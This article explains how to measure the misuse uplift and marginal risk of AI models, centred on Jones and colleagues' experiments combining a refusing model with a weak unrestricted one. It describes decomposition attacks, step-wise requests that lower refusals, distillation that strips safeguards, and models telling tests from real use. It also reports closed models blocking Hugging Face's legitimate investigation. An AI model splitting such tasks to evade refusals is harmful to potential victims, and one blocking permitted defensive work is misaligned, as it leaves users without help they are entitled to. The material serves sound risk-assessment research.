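# Measuring how much misuse risk AI models add in combination

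## Uplift, marginal risk and why single-model tests can miss both

Misuse testing measures how much an AI model could help someone cause harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Companies that build large models usually test only the model they are about to release, but someone who wants to cause harm can use several. Some of the most capable models refuse harmful requests, while many weaker ones refuse little or nothing. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argued that a person can combine one model of each kind to do what neither allows alone, and supported the claim with experiments.

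### Terms

Uplift is how much better a person or program does at a harmful task with a given tool than without it. To take a harmless example, if novices bake a good loaf 5 times in 10 from memory and 8 times in 10 with a recipe app, the app's uplift for novices is 3 more good loaves in every 10 attempts. Uplift also depends on the baker, so a professional who always succeeds without the app gets no uplift from it.

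The baseline is the set of tools the tester assumes people already have. If the novices all own a cookbook, the fair comparison is between the app and the cookbook, and the uplift may shrink to one loaf in 10.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds over a stated baseline. A fifth shop selling crowbars, in a town that already has four, hardly changes the risk of burglary, however large that risk is. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of openly released models as the extent to which they raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. It examines seven commonly feared kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and attacks on computer systems, and finds that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk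 Management Framework* (2026) reports the same problem: most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. Even if each release adds only a little risk, ten releases can raise the total a good deal, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A guarded model is a capable model that refuses harmful requests, or that its provider runs behind filters. An unrestricted model answers harmful requests like any others, but with no assurance that its answers are right.

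Most unrestricted models started out as open-weight models. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what a model has learned, and anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". People use a closed model through a company's service instead. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back the copies and, by default, does not see what people do with them.

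Open-weight models aren't necessarily unrestricted, though. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 on a benchmark of how consistently models refuse requests for help with terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A copy modified to remove the refusals scored about 3.

### The usual test before release

Most leading developers publish their misuse tests in a report on each new model, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes. To measure capability, the developer gives the model questions and tasks from a dangerous field and records the share it gets right. Testers often use a helpful-only version, a copy without refusals, so that a low score reflects inability rather than refusal. They compare the score with those of human experts and other models, and with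 thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which surveys company practice, lists both rule-out thresholds, below which a developer treats the dangerous capability as absent, and rule-in thresholds, above which it treats it as present. To measure behaviour, the developer sends harmful requests to the version it plans to release and counts the refusals.

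Anthropic (2026) reports in its online hub of test summaries on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026. Working as a coding agent, the model received 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. It refused 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor. In four automated tests on chemical and biological weapons, it scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 meets its CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, but not the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns new ones. Anthropic released the model behind automated filters that look for attempts to make such weapons. All of these results describe Haiku 5.5 by itself, and the weapons results are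 compared with those of other Claude models.

Such tests have known weaknesses even for assessing a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

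A threshold also doesn't measure marginal risk. A score above it shows what a model can do, and the score would be the same if ten freely available models could do it too. OpenAI partly addressed marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave extra weight to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology, and compared gpt-oss with models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. That comparison does not measure what a person gains by using two of the models.

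### A terrorism benchmark that scores models one by one

Outside testers mostly work in the same way. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes testing 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from terrorist use cases, taking one answer to each prompt with no follow-up. Graders judged that around a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily turns up.

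Models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so counting opening refusals would have overstated how often they withheld it. Changing the user's stated purpose, while keeping the technical content of the request the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two open models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor because the pilot was in English only and covered 26 of the 151 uses on its list.

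The pilot uses "uplift" to describe a property of an answer, whereas uplift as defined above concerns what people manage to do. An answer can beat a search engine and still leave its reader no nearer to success. The organisation concedes a similar limit in its larger second run, in October 2026. CBS News reports that the score measures only whether a model supplies the requested content, not whether the reader could use it. The October run put 627 requests to each model and ranked 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 more gave useful advice and two passed provisionally. The 81 are the "three in five" that other coverage reported as failing.

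Each run scores and ranks the models. In the pilot, Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while the two stripped models were among the lowest. Neither run measures what a person could do with one model from each end of that ranking. The stripped models' scores do not help much either, because they show that a model answers but give little indication of how good a plan or piece of code it can produce.

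### The gap

A harmful task may require both capability, meaning the model can produce a correct result, and willingness, which here means only that it answers instead of refusing. A guarded model can be capable but refuse, while a weak unrestricted model can answer but get the result wrong. Neither completes the task, so both pass a test that flags only models able and willing to complete it.

Let s(E) be the share of test tasks that a person completes with a set of models E. The marginal effect of a new model m is s(E and m together) − s(E), whereas a single-model test gives s(m). Suppose a guarded model scores 2% and an unrestricted one scores 3%. A person who has both can ignore either, so the two together should score at least about 3%. The separate scores don't set an upper limit below 100%, so the combined score could be 3% or 60%, and the tester has to run the two models together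 to find out.

Tests on helpful-only versions close part of this gap. If a capable model fails a task even with its refusals off, a weaker partner will seldom make the attempt succeed, because the partner mainly adds willingness to comply, which the helpful-only version already had. The partner may still help if it is better at some part of the task. The gap remains for models that do well with their refusals off. Anthropic reports in a September 2026 system card that the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns, although it also considers that test saturated. The case for releasing such a model relies on refusals and filters, and the usual refusal rate measures only how one model responds to requests that break the developer's rules.

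A refusal limits what a model says, but not what people later do with its harmless answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that never produces a malicious output, can enable harm. They also cite an earlier argument by Glukhov and colleagues (2023) that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, since some malicious tasks consist entirely of harmless parts. A second, unrestricted model extends the problem to tasks with openly harmful parts, provided those parts are easy enough for it to do.

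Developers can respond by restricting answers that are harmless in themselves, and to some extent they do. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 also limit biology research capabilities with both good and bad uses. Such restrictions hinder legitimate users. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to use advanced closed models in the investigation. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards blocked the work as an apparent attack, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead.

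None of this shows that the gap is large for any given task. If the unrestricted model can do the task alone, the guarded one adds nothing, and Tech Against Terrorism puts some models stripped of their safeguards only months behind the frontier. If the hard part is itself recognisably harmful, the guarded model refuses it and the weak model cannot do it. If the obstacle is materials or laboratory skill, better text from any number of models may change little. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that someone who could produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from a combination, unless they want to automate the work. Whether a particular pair adds anything therefore has to be measured for each task.

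### Combining in use and combining in training

A person can combine two models in different ways. In the case described so far, they use both on one task, taking some outputs from each. The guarded model has to be available while they work. Its developer receives the requests, could in principle notice a pattern, and can close the account.

The other way is distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used method, which developers apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The same post accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial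 Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling US companies' models since late 2024 or earlier. A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on what it called early evidence, that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

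Anthropic argues that copies made in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a company that trains on another's answers has no need to reproduce its filters, but Anthropic is an interested party and its claim is general. The terrorism pilot offers a little evidence against it, because the model from MiniMax, one of the accused companies, ranked close behind Claude and Falcon3 among the safest. That ranking does not establish how the model handles biology or hacking, or how much it learned from Claude.

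The two routes call for different measurements. Assessors can detect the effect of side-by-side use only by testing the models together. After distillation, the borrowed capability is in the second model's weights, so a test of that model alone can detect it, even if the first developer has since cut off all access. Attributing the capability to distillation is harder, because a tester would need to know how well the second model would have done without the borrowed training data, and outsiders rarely have a version trained without it to compare.

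### Jailbreaks and collusion

Misusing models in combination differs from jailbreaking, which tricks a guarded model into giving the harmful answer itself. Some jailbreaks use a second model to prepare the trick, but the failure is still in the guarded model, and stronger refusals are a sensible remedy. In the combinations that Jones and colleagues describe, the guarded model's refusals work as its developer intended, so strengthening them against tricks would not help.

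Collusion occurs when AI agents, which are models that take actions with some independence, coordinate with each other against the wishes of the people in charge. Jones and colleagues cite initial evidence from Motwani and colleagues (2024) that agents can do this. When a person combines models for misuse, the person or a script they wrote does the coordinating. The models need not exchange any messages, and if they don't, a monitor that checks for suspicious traffic between agents would find nothing.

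## Choosing what the new model is compared with

In the formula s(E and m together) − s(E), E is the set of tools people already have, and the tester decides which ones to include. Two testers can run the same model on the same tasks, include different tools in E, and report very different marginal risks without either making a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems at all and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only its competitors'.

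### Five possible baselines

A tester can give one group internet search and another group search plus the new model. The difference between their scores measures how much the model helps someone who would otherwise use no AI. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that assessments of chemical, biological and cyber misuse typically make this comparison, openly or implicitly. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. But this comparison leaves out every other model, so a new model could beat search by 40 points and still be no better than one that people have used for free for a year. Large search engines also now show AI-written answers above their results, so a control group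 with ordinary search gets some help from AI unless the tester blocks it.

When an experiment isn't possible, risk modellers estimate the no-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and has an expert in the field review each scenario in full at least once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a no-AI baseline to scenarios such as ransomware against a small company, then models how the risk changes when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This gives the marginal risk of AI in general, which may be what a government wants to know, but not the marginal risk of any one model. Historical records also become less useful over time, because recent incidents include attackers who already use AI. For rare catastrophes, there are few records.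 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that modellers may then need expert judgement, and that researchers have done little to explore its limits for frontier AI.

A tester can also fix a past date and compare every new model with the tools of that time. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before allowing for safeguards. Because the baseline stays the same, the results for successive releases can be compared directly. However, the tester cannot separate the new model's effect from that of models already in circulation. A developer that releases a near-copy of a model anyone can download would report the same large increase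 in risk as the developer that released the original. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, so a tester who wants to rerun a 2023 baseline may find that some of its models are no longer available.

Comparing a model with the developer's own previous one shows what the upgrade changed. This is technically the cleanest comparison, because the developer can run both models with the same settings, tasks and graders, and has a helpful-only version of each. Outsiders use it too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the result depends on the release schedule. A developer that ships a 12-point gain as four updates of 3 points reports 3 points each time. And if the previous model was already too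 dangerous to release, the comparison would not reveal it.

A developer can compare its new model with a rival's to see whether the release would offer a misuser anything that the rival's model does not. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks had referred to this kind of comparison by October 2025, but they doubt that companies can do it well. A developer has to estimate the capability of a model it did not build, often from published scores on tests that differ from its own, and then judge safeguards that the rival may have good reasons to keep secret. The comparison also assumes that a misuser would use only one of the two models.

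The last option is to put everything now available into E (search, ordinary software, closed models behind their safeguards and unrestricted open-weight models) and let people use it all together. Only this baseline can show what the new model adds to a combination. It also takes the most work to set up, goes out of date with every notable release, and may include tools that real misusers don't have in practice, because they don't know which models to use or can't run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The comparison also doesn't show how high the risk was before the new model arrived.

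### Six steps, with other models in the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues adapt threat modelling from computer security into a six-step framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. They wrote it to compare a world with open models to a world without them, so each step changes somewhat when the question is what one new model adds to many others.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have. With other models in the baseline, the resources include a list of the models that this person can reach and has the skill to combine. An individual with a laptop and a state agency have different lists.

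2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Here the assessor now removes only the new model and leaves the rest in place. The existing risk is what people can do with those other models together, which may be well above what they can do with the best one.

3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images. Some defences act on the harmful result, whatever produced it: an email filter can catch a fraudulent message regardless of which model wrote it. The refusals of a particular model protect much less if another reachable model will do the refused part, so the assessor shouldn't count them at full strength.

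4. Gather evidence of marginal risk. In the original framework, a language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia merely duplicates a risk that exists already. With several models, duplication is only one possibility, and the assessor has to run the new model alongside the others to rule out a combined effect. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this. They allow comparisons with baselines other than the present state of the world, including hypothetical ones, and give the example of comparing an open release with a restricted one. That comparison, they add, requires checking how well the restricted model's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.

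5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk. New models can help defenders too, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. When a misuser splits a task between models, however, the developer of the closed one sees only its share of the requests, and the developer of an open-weight one by default sees nothing.

6. State uncertainties and assumptions. To forecasts of cost and capability, the assessor adds the exact models in the baseline, the date, and whether any of them might be withdrawn.

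Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't establish an increase in marginal risk by itself.

Their two worked examples show how much the baseline matters. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in February 2024. They found no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and attackers already had fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many unusual inputs until something breaks. For digitally altered sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models could be adapted to a specific person, non-experts could use them, and many ran on a phone or laptop.

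Suppose a developer releases another open image model of the same quality into the world they described. Its marginal risk is considerable compared with Photoshop but close to zero compared with everything already available, because that includes similar tools. The people in the images are harmed just as much whichever comparison is used.

### Baselines before and after modern AI

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, argue that developers should treat risk measured against a pre-AI baseline and risk measured against a post-AI baseline as different measurements, and state which one they are reporting. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies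 and found them inconsistent in specifying which kind they used. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each new model can look safe enough while the models collectively make the world unacceptably dangerous. They also ask developers to be more open about the factors behind the risk and to prepare ways of reducing the aggregate risk in time.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes static historical standards from marginal assessments. Under a static standard, a developer sets its threshold at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. Under a marginal assessment, the baseline moves as other models appear. Small increases in risk can then add up without any single model crossing a threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep." It also notes that a single careless developer can shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

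These two distinctions overlap, but pre-AI and post-AI describe what is in the baseline, while fixed and moving describe whether it changes. A developer could create a fixed post-AI baseline by listing every model available in October 2026 and using that list for the next five years. This baseline would reveal later gradual increases in risk but miss any before October 2026. Calling a 2023 baseline "pre-AI" is also imprecise, since ChatGPT was already public by then. A developer that chooses 2023 should give the month and list the models.

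### Ten small releases

In a hypothetical example of creep, people using everything available complete 10% of a set of harmful test tasks. Developers then release ten models one after another, and each raises the success rate by 3 percentage points over everything before it. Every developer has promised to act if its model adds more than 5 points.

| Release | Success before | Success after | Added over the last baseline | Added since the start |
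|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 22% | 25% | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 37% | 40% | 3 | 30 |

No single release crosses the threshold, but the success rate rises by 30 points, to four times its starting value. If the developers had measured from the starting point, the second release would have triggered the promise. With a moving baseline and a threshold of 5 points, N releases can add as much as 5N points without triggering it.

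Measurement error makes creep harder to notice. Suppose each test uses 100 tasks and success is around 25%. The difference between two independent tests then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 6 points. A statistician could not clearly distinguish any of the 3-point steps from zero, but could easily detect the full rise from 10% to 40%.

Relative figures would hide it further. The first release raises success by 30% of its previous level (3 points on 10) and the tenth by about 8% (3 points on 37), so later releases seem to matter less even though each adds the same amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues for stating increases in absolute terms, because heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, and a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is therefore many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

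Real releases will be less regular than this. Some will add nothing, one may add 20 points, and success on any fixed set of tasks eventually reaches a ceiling. If one developer releases a model that adds 20 points, every later developer can match it and report an increase of zero. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible company in effect sets the standard. They call the slower version, in which small increases add up, a "boiling frog" dynamic.

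### Including other models can raise the measured risk as well as lower it

Both of those worries are about a baseline that makes new models look safer than they should, which happens when the other models can already do the task. If the other models instead supply something the new one withholds, adding them to the baseline makes the new model look riskier.

Two more hypothetical tasks involve one new guarded model. In task A, the new model answers most of the requests, and so do several older models. In task B, one difficult step looks harmless, and only the new model does it well. The remaining steps are easy but openly harmful, so the new model refuses them, while an older unrestricted model will do them.

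| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 10% | 5% |
| Search and the new model | 55% | 7% |
| Marginal effect over search | 45 points | 2 points |
| Everything now available | 58% | 12% |
| Everything now available and the new model | 60% | 40% |
| Marginal effect over everything | 2 points | 28 points |

A tester who compared the new model only with search would conclude that it is dangerous for task A and harmless for task B. Including everything available in the baseline reverses both conclusions. The older models already provided nearly all of the help with task A, while for task B the new model supplies the one step that nobody could do before and the unrestricted model does the rest.

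The broader baseline can therefore make a new model look safer or riskier, depending on the task. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as a baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and the warning is sound for tasks like A. For tasks like B, leaving the other models out of the baseline makes the new model look safe. Averaging the two tasks would be misleading. The mean effect falls from 23.5 points over search to 15 points over everything, which would suggest that the broader baseline makes the model look safer and would hide the 28-point effect on task B.

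### Does a moving baseline avoid unfair blame?

The main argument for moving baselines is that a developer shouldn't be blamed for risk that would exist without its model. If anyone can download a model that completes 58% of task A, withholding a new model that raises this to 60% prevents very little harm and denies everyone its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a static standard could handicap a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with rivals but accept that the reasoning is intuitive.

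Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which lowering safeguards to match an equally capable rival would leave total misuse risk the same, and a developer can check whether they hold. Misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no additional benefit from using both models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, citing Jones and colleagues on combinations. Task B falls far short of meeting the third condition.

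The argument that a model "exists anyway" is weaker for closed models because, as Raman and colleagues point out, a provider can withdraw them quickly, unlike open-weight models. A rival's closed model exists only as long as the rival keeps selling it, and a developer's own previous model exists because the developer keeps it running. Counting that previous model as part of the background lets the developer use one of its decisions to excuse the next. Even for open-weight models, where the argument is strongest, Raman and colleagues reject comparing one release with the last, because each release is permanent.

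Rival companies also don't decide independently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Each can then argue that its own model makes no difference because of the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts would hold all five liable.

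The argument does hold against using a fixed baseline alone. In the example above, that would wrongly attribute a 30-point increase to the tenth developer's model, which added 3 points. But the 30-point increase is still real, and readers can't find it if the developer reports only the 3.

### A pair to report

An assessor should therefore report two comparisons. The first uses a fixed baseline of internet search and ordinary software without modern AI, with AI-written answers switched off and web pages limited by date where possible. This is easier to reproduce than a baseline that includes specific models from 2023, which their developers could retire. The second uses all the tools now available, which people can combine freely.

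Call the fixed set E₀ and the current set Eₜ. The assessor measures success under three conditions, which are E₀, Eₜ, and Eₜ with the new model m, and reports two differences:

- total increase = s(Eₜ and m together) − s(E₀)
- increase from this release = s(Eₜ and m together) − s(Eₜ)

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives s(Eₜ) − s(E₀), the increase that had built up before the release. For the tenth release in the earlier example, the report would give a total increase of 30 points, with 3 from this model and 27 from before it. All three conditions need the same tasks, graders and kind of user, or the subtraction will mix the effect of the models with the effect of the test.

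The total covers all the models together, and the report should label it that way. Dividing it among them takes other methods. A developer can still compare the new model with its predecessor to find out what an upgrade changed, or with a rival's model to understand its position. Neither comparison can replace the pair, because they leave out combinations and don't measure the total.

The assessor also has to publish what is in Eₜ: each model and its version, whether its refusals were intact, and which models are the developer's own. Outsiders can't check a marginal figure without that list. They often can't check the limits companies set either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an external party could verify.

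## Testing two models separately and together

Measuring what a new model adds to everything people can already use takes many runs with many tools. A pair test is the smallest version of that measurement. The tester picks one guarded model and one unrestricted model, gives them the same harmful test tasks separately and then together, and compares the success rates. If the pair scores higher than either model alone, the tester still has to check whether combining the models caused the gain, because working in steps can raise a score even when one model does all the work.

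### The runs a pair test needs

1. Each model alone, asked directly. The tester puts the whole task to the model in one request. If the unrestricted model succeeds, a misuser has no need of the guarded one. If the guarded model succeeds, its refusals have failed, and an ordinary single-model test would reveal that.

2. Each model alone, in steps. The same model handles the task as a series of smaller requests. This run rules out the explanation that the steps produced the gain and the second model contributed nothing. Steps can help a weak model because each request is easier. They can help a guarded model because it may refuse the whole task and still answer some of the smaller requests.

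3. Both models together, in steps. The tasks, the grader and the number of requests stay the same as in the previous run, so the only change is that two different models share the work.

4. The helpful-only version of the guarded model, alone. This run rules out the explanation that the tasks are simply too hard. If a version without refusals fails them too, a low score for the pair is no evidence that the refusals protect anyone.

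The helpful-only score is also a rough upper limit on the pair's score. Suppose the helpful-only version completes 60% of the tasks. If the pair completes 55%, the guarded model's refusals lower the score of a misuser with both models by only 5 points, compared with 50 points if the pair completes 10%. The pair can exceed the limit, for instance when the unrestricted model is better at some part of the task.

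The tester can then calculate the complementarity of the pair:

complementarity = s(both together) − the highest of the solo scores

The solo scores here are the four from the first two runs. They exclude the helpful-only version because misusers don't have it. Every score contains some chance error, so the highest of four tends to be a little too high, and the formula slightly understates the gain. A tester who records results for each task can apply a stricter standard. If one model alone solves 20 tasks out of 100 and the other solves a different 15, a person with both could solve 35 by trying each in turn, so a pair that scores 35 has gained nothing from working together.

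### An attacker who chooses among models

Jones and colleagues appear to have run the first test of a pair of models. They define the attacker as a procedure for choosing among the models in a set M. At turn n, the attacker looks at all previous requests and outputs, picks a model mₙ from M and a request xₙ, and receives the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). A success test r scores each output 1 or 0. The attacker wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N failed turns. If M contains only one model, this becomes an ordinary single-model test, so the solo and combined scores measure the same thing.

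The test is meaningful only if the attacker is limited. An attacker who could produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from a second model, but could still score 100% with even a very weak model by dictating the result for it to copy. Jones and colleagues name two situations in which such a limit is realistic. One is automation, where a person has to fix a single strategy in advance and let it run. The other is a task that no human could do alone.

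The researchers mostly study automation. For two of their four kinds of task, they chose one plan by hand and applied it to every task. For the other two, the weaker model did the planning. Nobody stepped in to rescue an individual attempt, which would have meant measuring the tester's skill along with the models'.

The version that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, also defines a model as safe with respect to a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself. They considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce malicious output, but rejected this because it would class a spell-checker as unsafe and would class as safe a frontier model that refuses malicious requests but enables new harms in combination with other models.

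### The vulnerable-code test

In the main experiment, each task asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw hidden in it. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced course and three flaws for each, making 300 tasks. The guarded models were Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The weaker models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from Mistral, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers tested all 15 pairs of one guarded and one weaker model.

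OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the results. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that the program both worked as delivered and contained the flaw. The table gives success rates for each weaker model, alone and with Claude 3 Opus.

| Weaker model | Alone, directly | Alone, in steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
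| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0.0% both directly and in steps. The preprint and the ICML text give identical figures for this experiment.

Llama 2 70B with Opus is the clearest case. The better of the two models scored 3.3% alone, and together they reached 42.7%, so the complementarity is 39.4 points. Mistral 7B gained 25.4 points, but it wasn't a safe model, since it completed about a quarter of the tasks alone.

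Mixtral's gain of 6.0 points is much less certain. Jones and colleagues report one-standard-deviation error bars of 2.5 points for Mixtral alone and 2.7 for the pair. If the two runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a gain of this size could easily be chance. With Claude 3 Haiku as partner, Mixtral scored 24.3%, slightly below its score alone. The published error bars are probably too narrow, because they match a formula that treats all 300 tasks as independent, even though each programming problem is shared by three tasks.

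Of the 15 pairs, 13 scored higher than either model did alone. The other two, Mixtral with Haiku and Llama 2 13B with Haiku, fell short of the better solo score by no more than one point.

### Why the run in steps matters

Steps alone made the two Mistral models worse on vulnerable code. Both answered nearly every request however the researchers asked, so steps couldn't get more answers from them. A likely reason for the drop is that a mistake in one step carries over into the next. Without the direct runs, Mistral 7B's gain would have looked like 32.7 points instead of 25.4, and Mixtral's 15.0 instead of 6.0.

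On other tasks, working in steps helped a great deal. In one experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to turn a simulated reader against a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded with 47.3% of its tweets when it wrote them directly, 68.0% when it worked in steps, and 71.7% when it worked with Claude 3 Opus. The pair beat the direct run by 24.4 points but the run in steps by only 3.7, about one standard error, so most of the apparent benefit of a second model came from the steps.

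Asking in steps can also make a guarded model refuse less often, even without a second model. Claude 3 Haiku refused 85.4% of requests for hacking scripts when asked directly and 55.4% when asked in steps, and its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8%. Adding Opus raised the success rate to 13.1%. Jones and colleagues count this as an improvement from combining models, but the 2.3-point gain over Haiku alone in steps is well within the margin of error.

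Refusal rates also help explain low scores. Llama 2 70B refused 46.3% of vulnerable-code requests when asked directly and only 3.0% when asked in steps, but its success rate barely changed. Its main problem was a lack of ability, which Opus supplied. For Llama 2 13B, the main problem was refusal. It refused 97.3% of direct requests and 83.7% when working with Opus, and that pair succeeded only 4.0% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 7B refused less often and did better. A tester who picks a weak partner that still refuses will therefore underestimate what a pair can do. The refusal figures are approximate because the researchers counted any answer that didn't open like a Python program as a refusal.

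### The other three kinds of task

Jones and colleagues ran the same comparison on hacking scripts, nude images of adults and the manipulative tweets. The safeguarded model in each pair was Claude 3 Opus for text and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for images, and neither succeeded more than 1.5% of the time alone on any of these tasks.

| Task | Weaker model | Alone, directly | Alone, in steps | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
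| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Images, yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| Tweets, one reader | Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, two readers at once | Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

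The image results are the best evidence that the effect doesn't depend on an AI grader. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They could not run DALL-E 3 alone in steps because it did not then allow editing. The hacking set has only 130 tasks, so its error bars are wider, and Mistral 7B's small gain there may be noise.

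The tweet experiment is the weakest of the four. GPT-4 simulated the readers from the posting history of accounts tied to a Russian disinformation operation, so no real person's opinion changed. The researchers report that the benefit of combining grew from 5% with one reader to 33% with two, which they take as a sign that combining matters more on harder tasks. Those are relative gains over the run in steps. In points, the gain grew from 3.7 to 8.4, a much smaller increase.

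Jones and colleagues write in their lay summary that combinations sometimes outperform individual models by a factor of ten. This is true of Llama 2 70B on vulnerable code and of images in unrealistic settings, but the individual models scored close to zero in those cases, so almost any gain produces a large ratio. For Mistral 7B on vulnerable code, the factor is two.

### How far the results can be trusted

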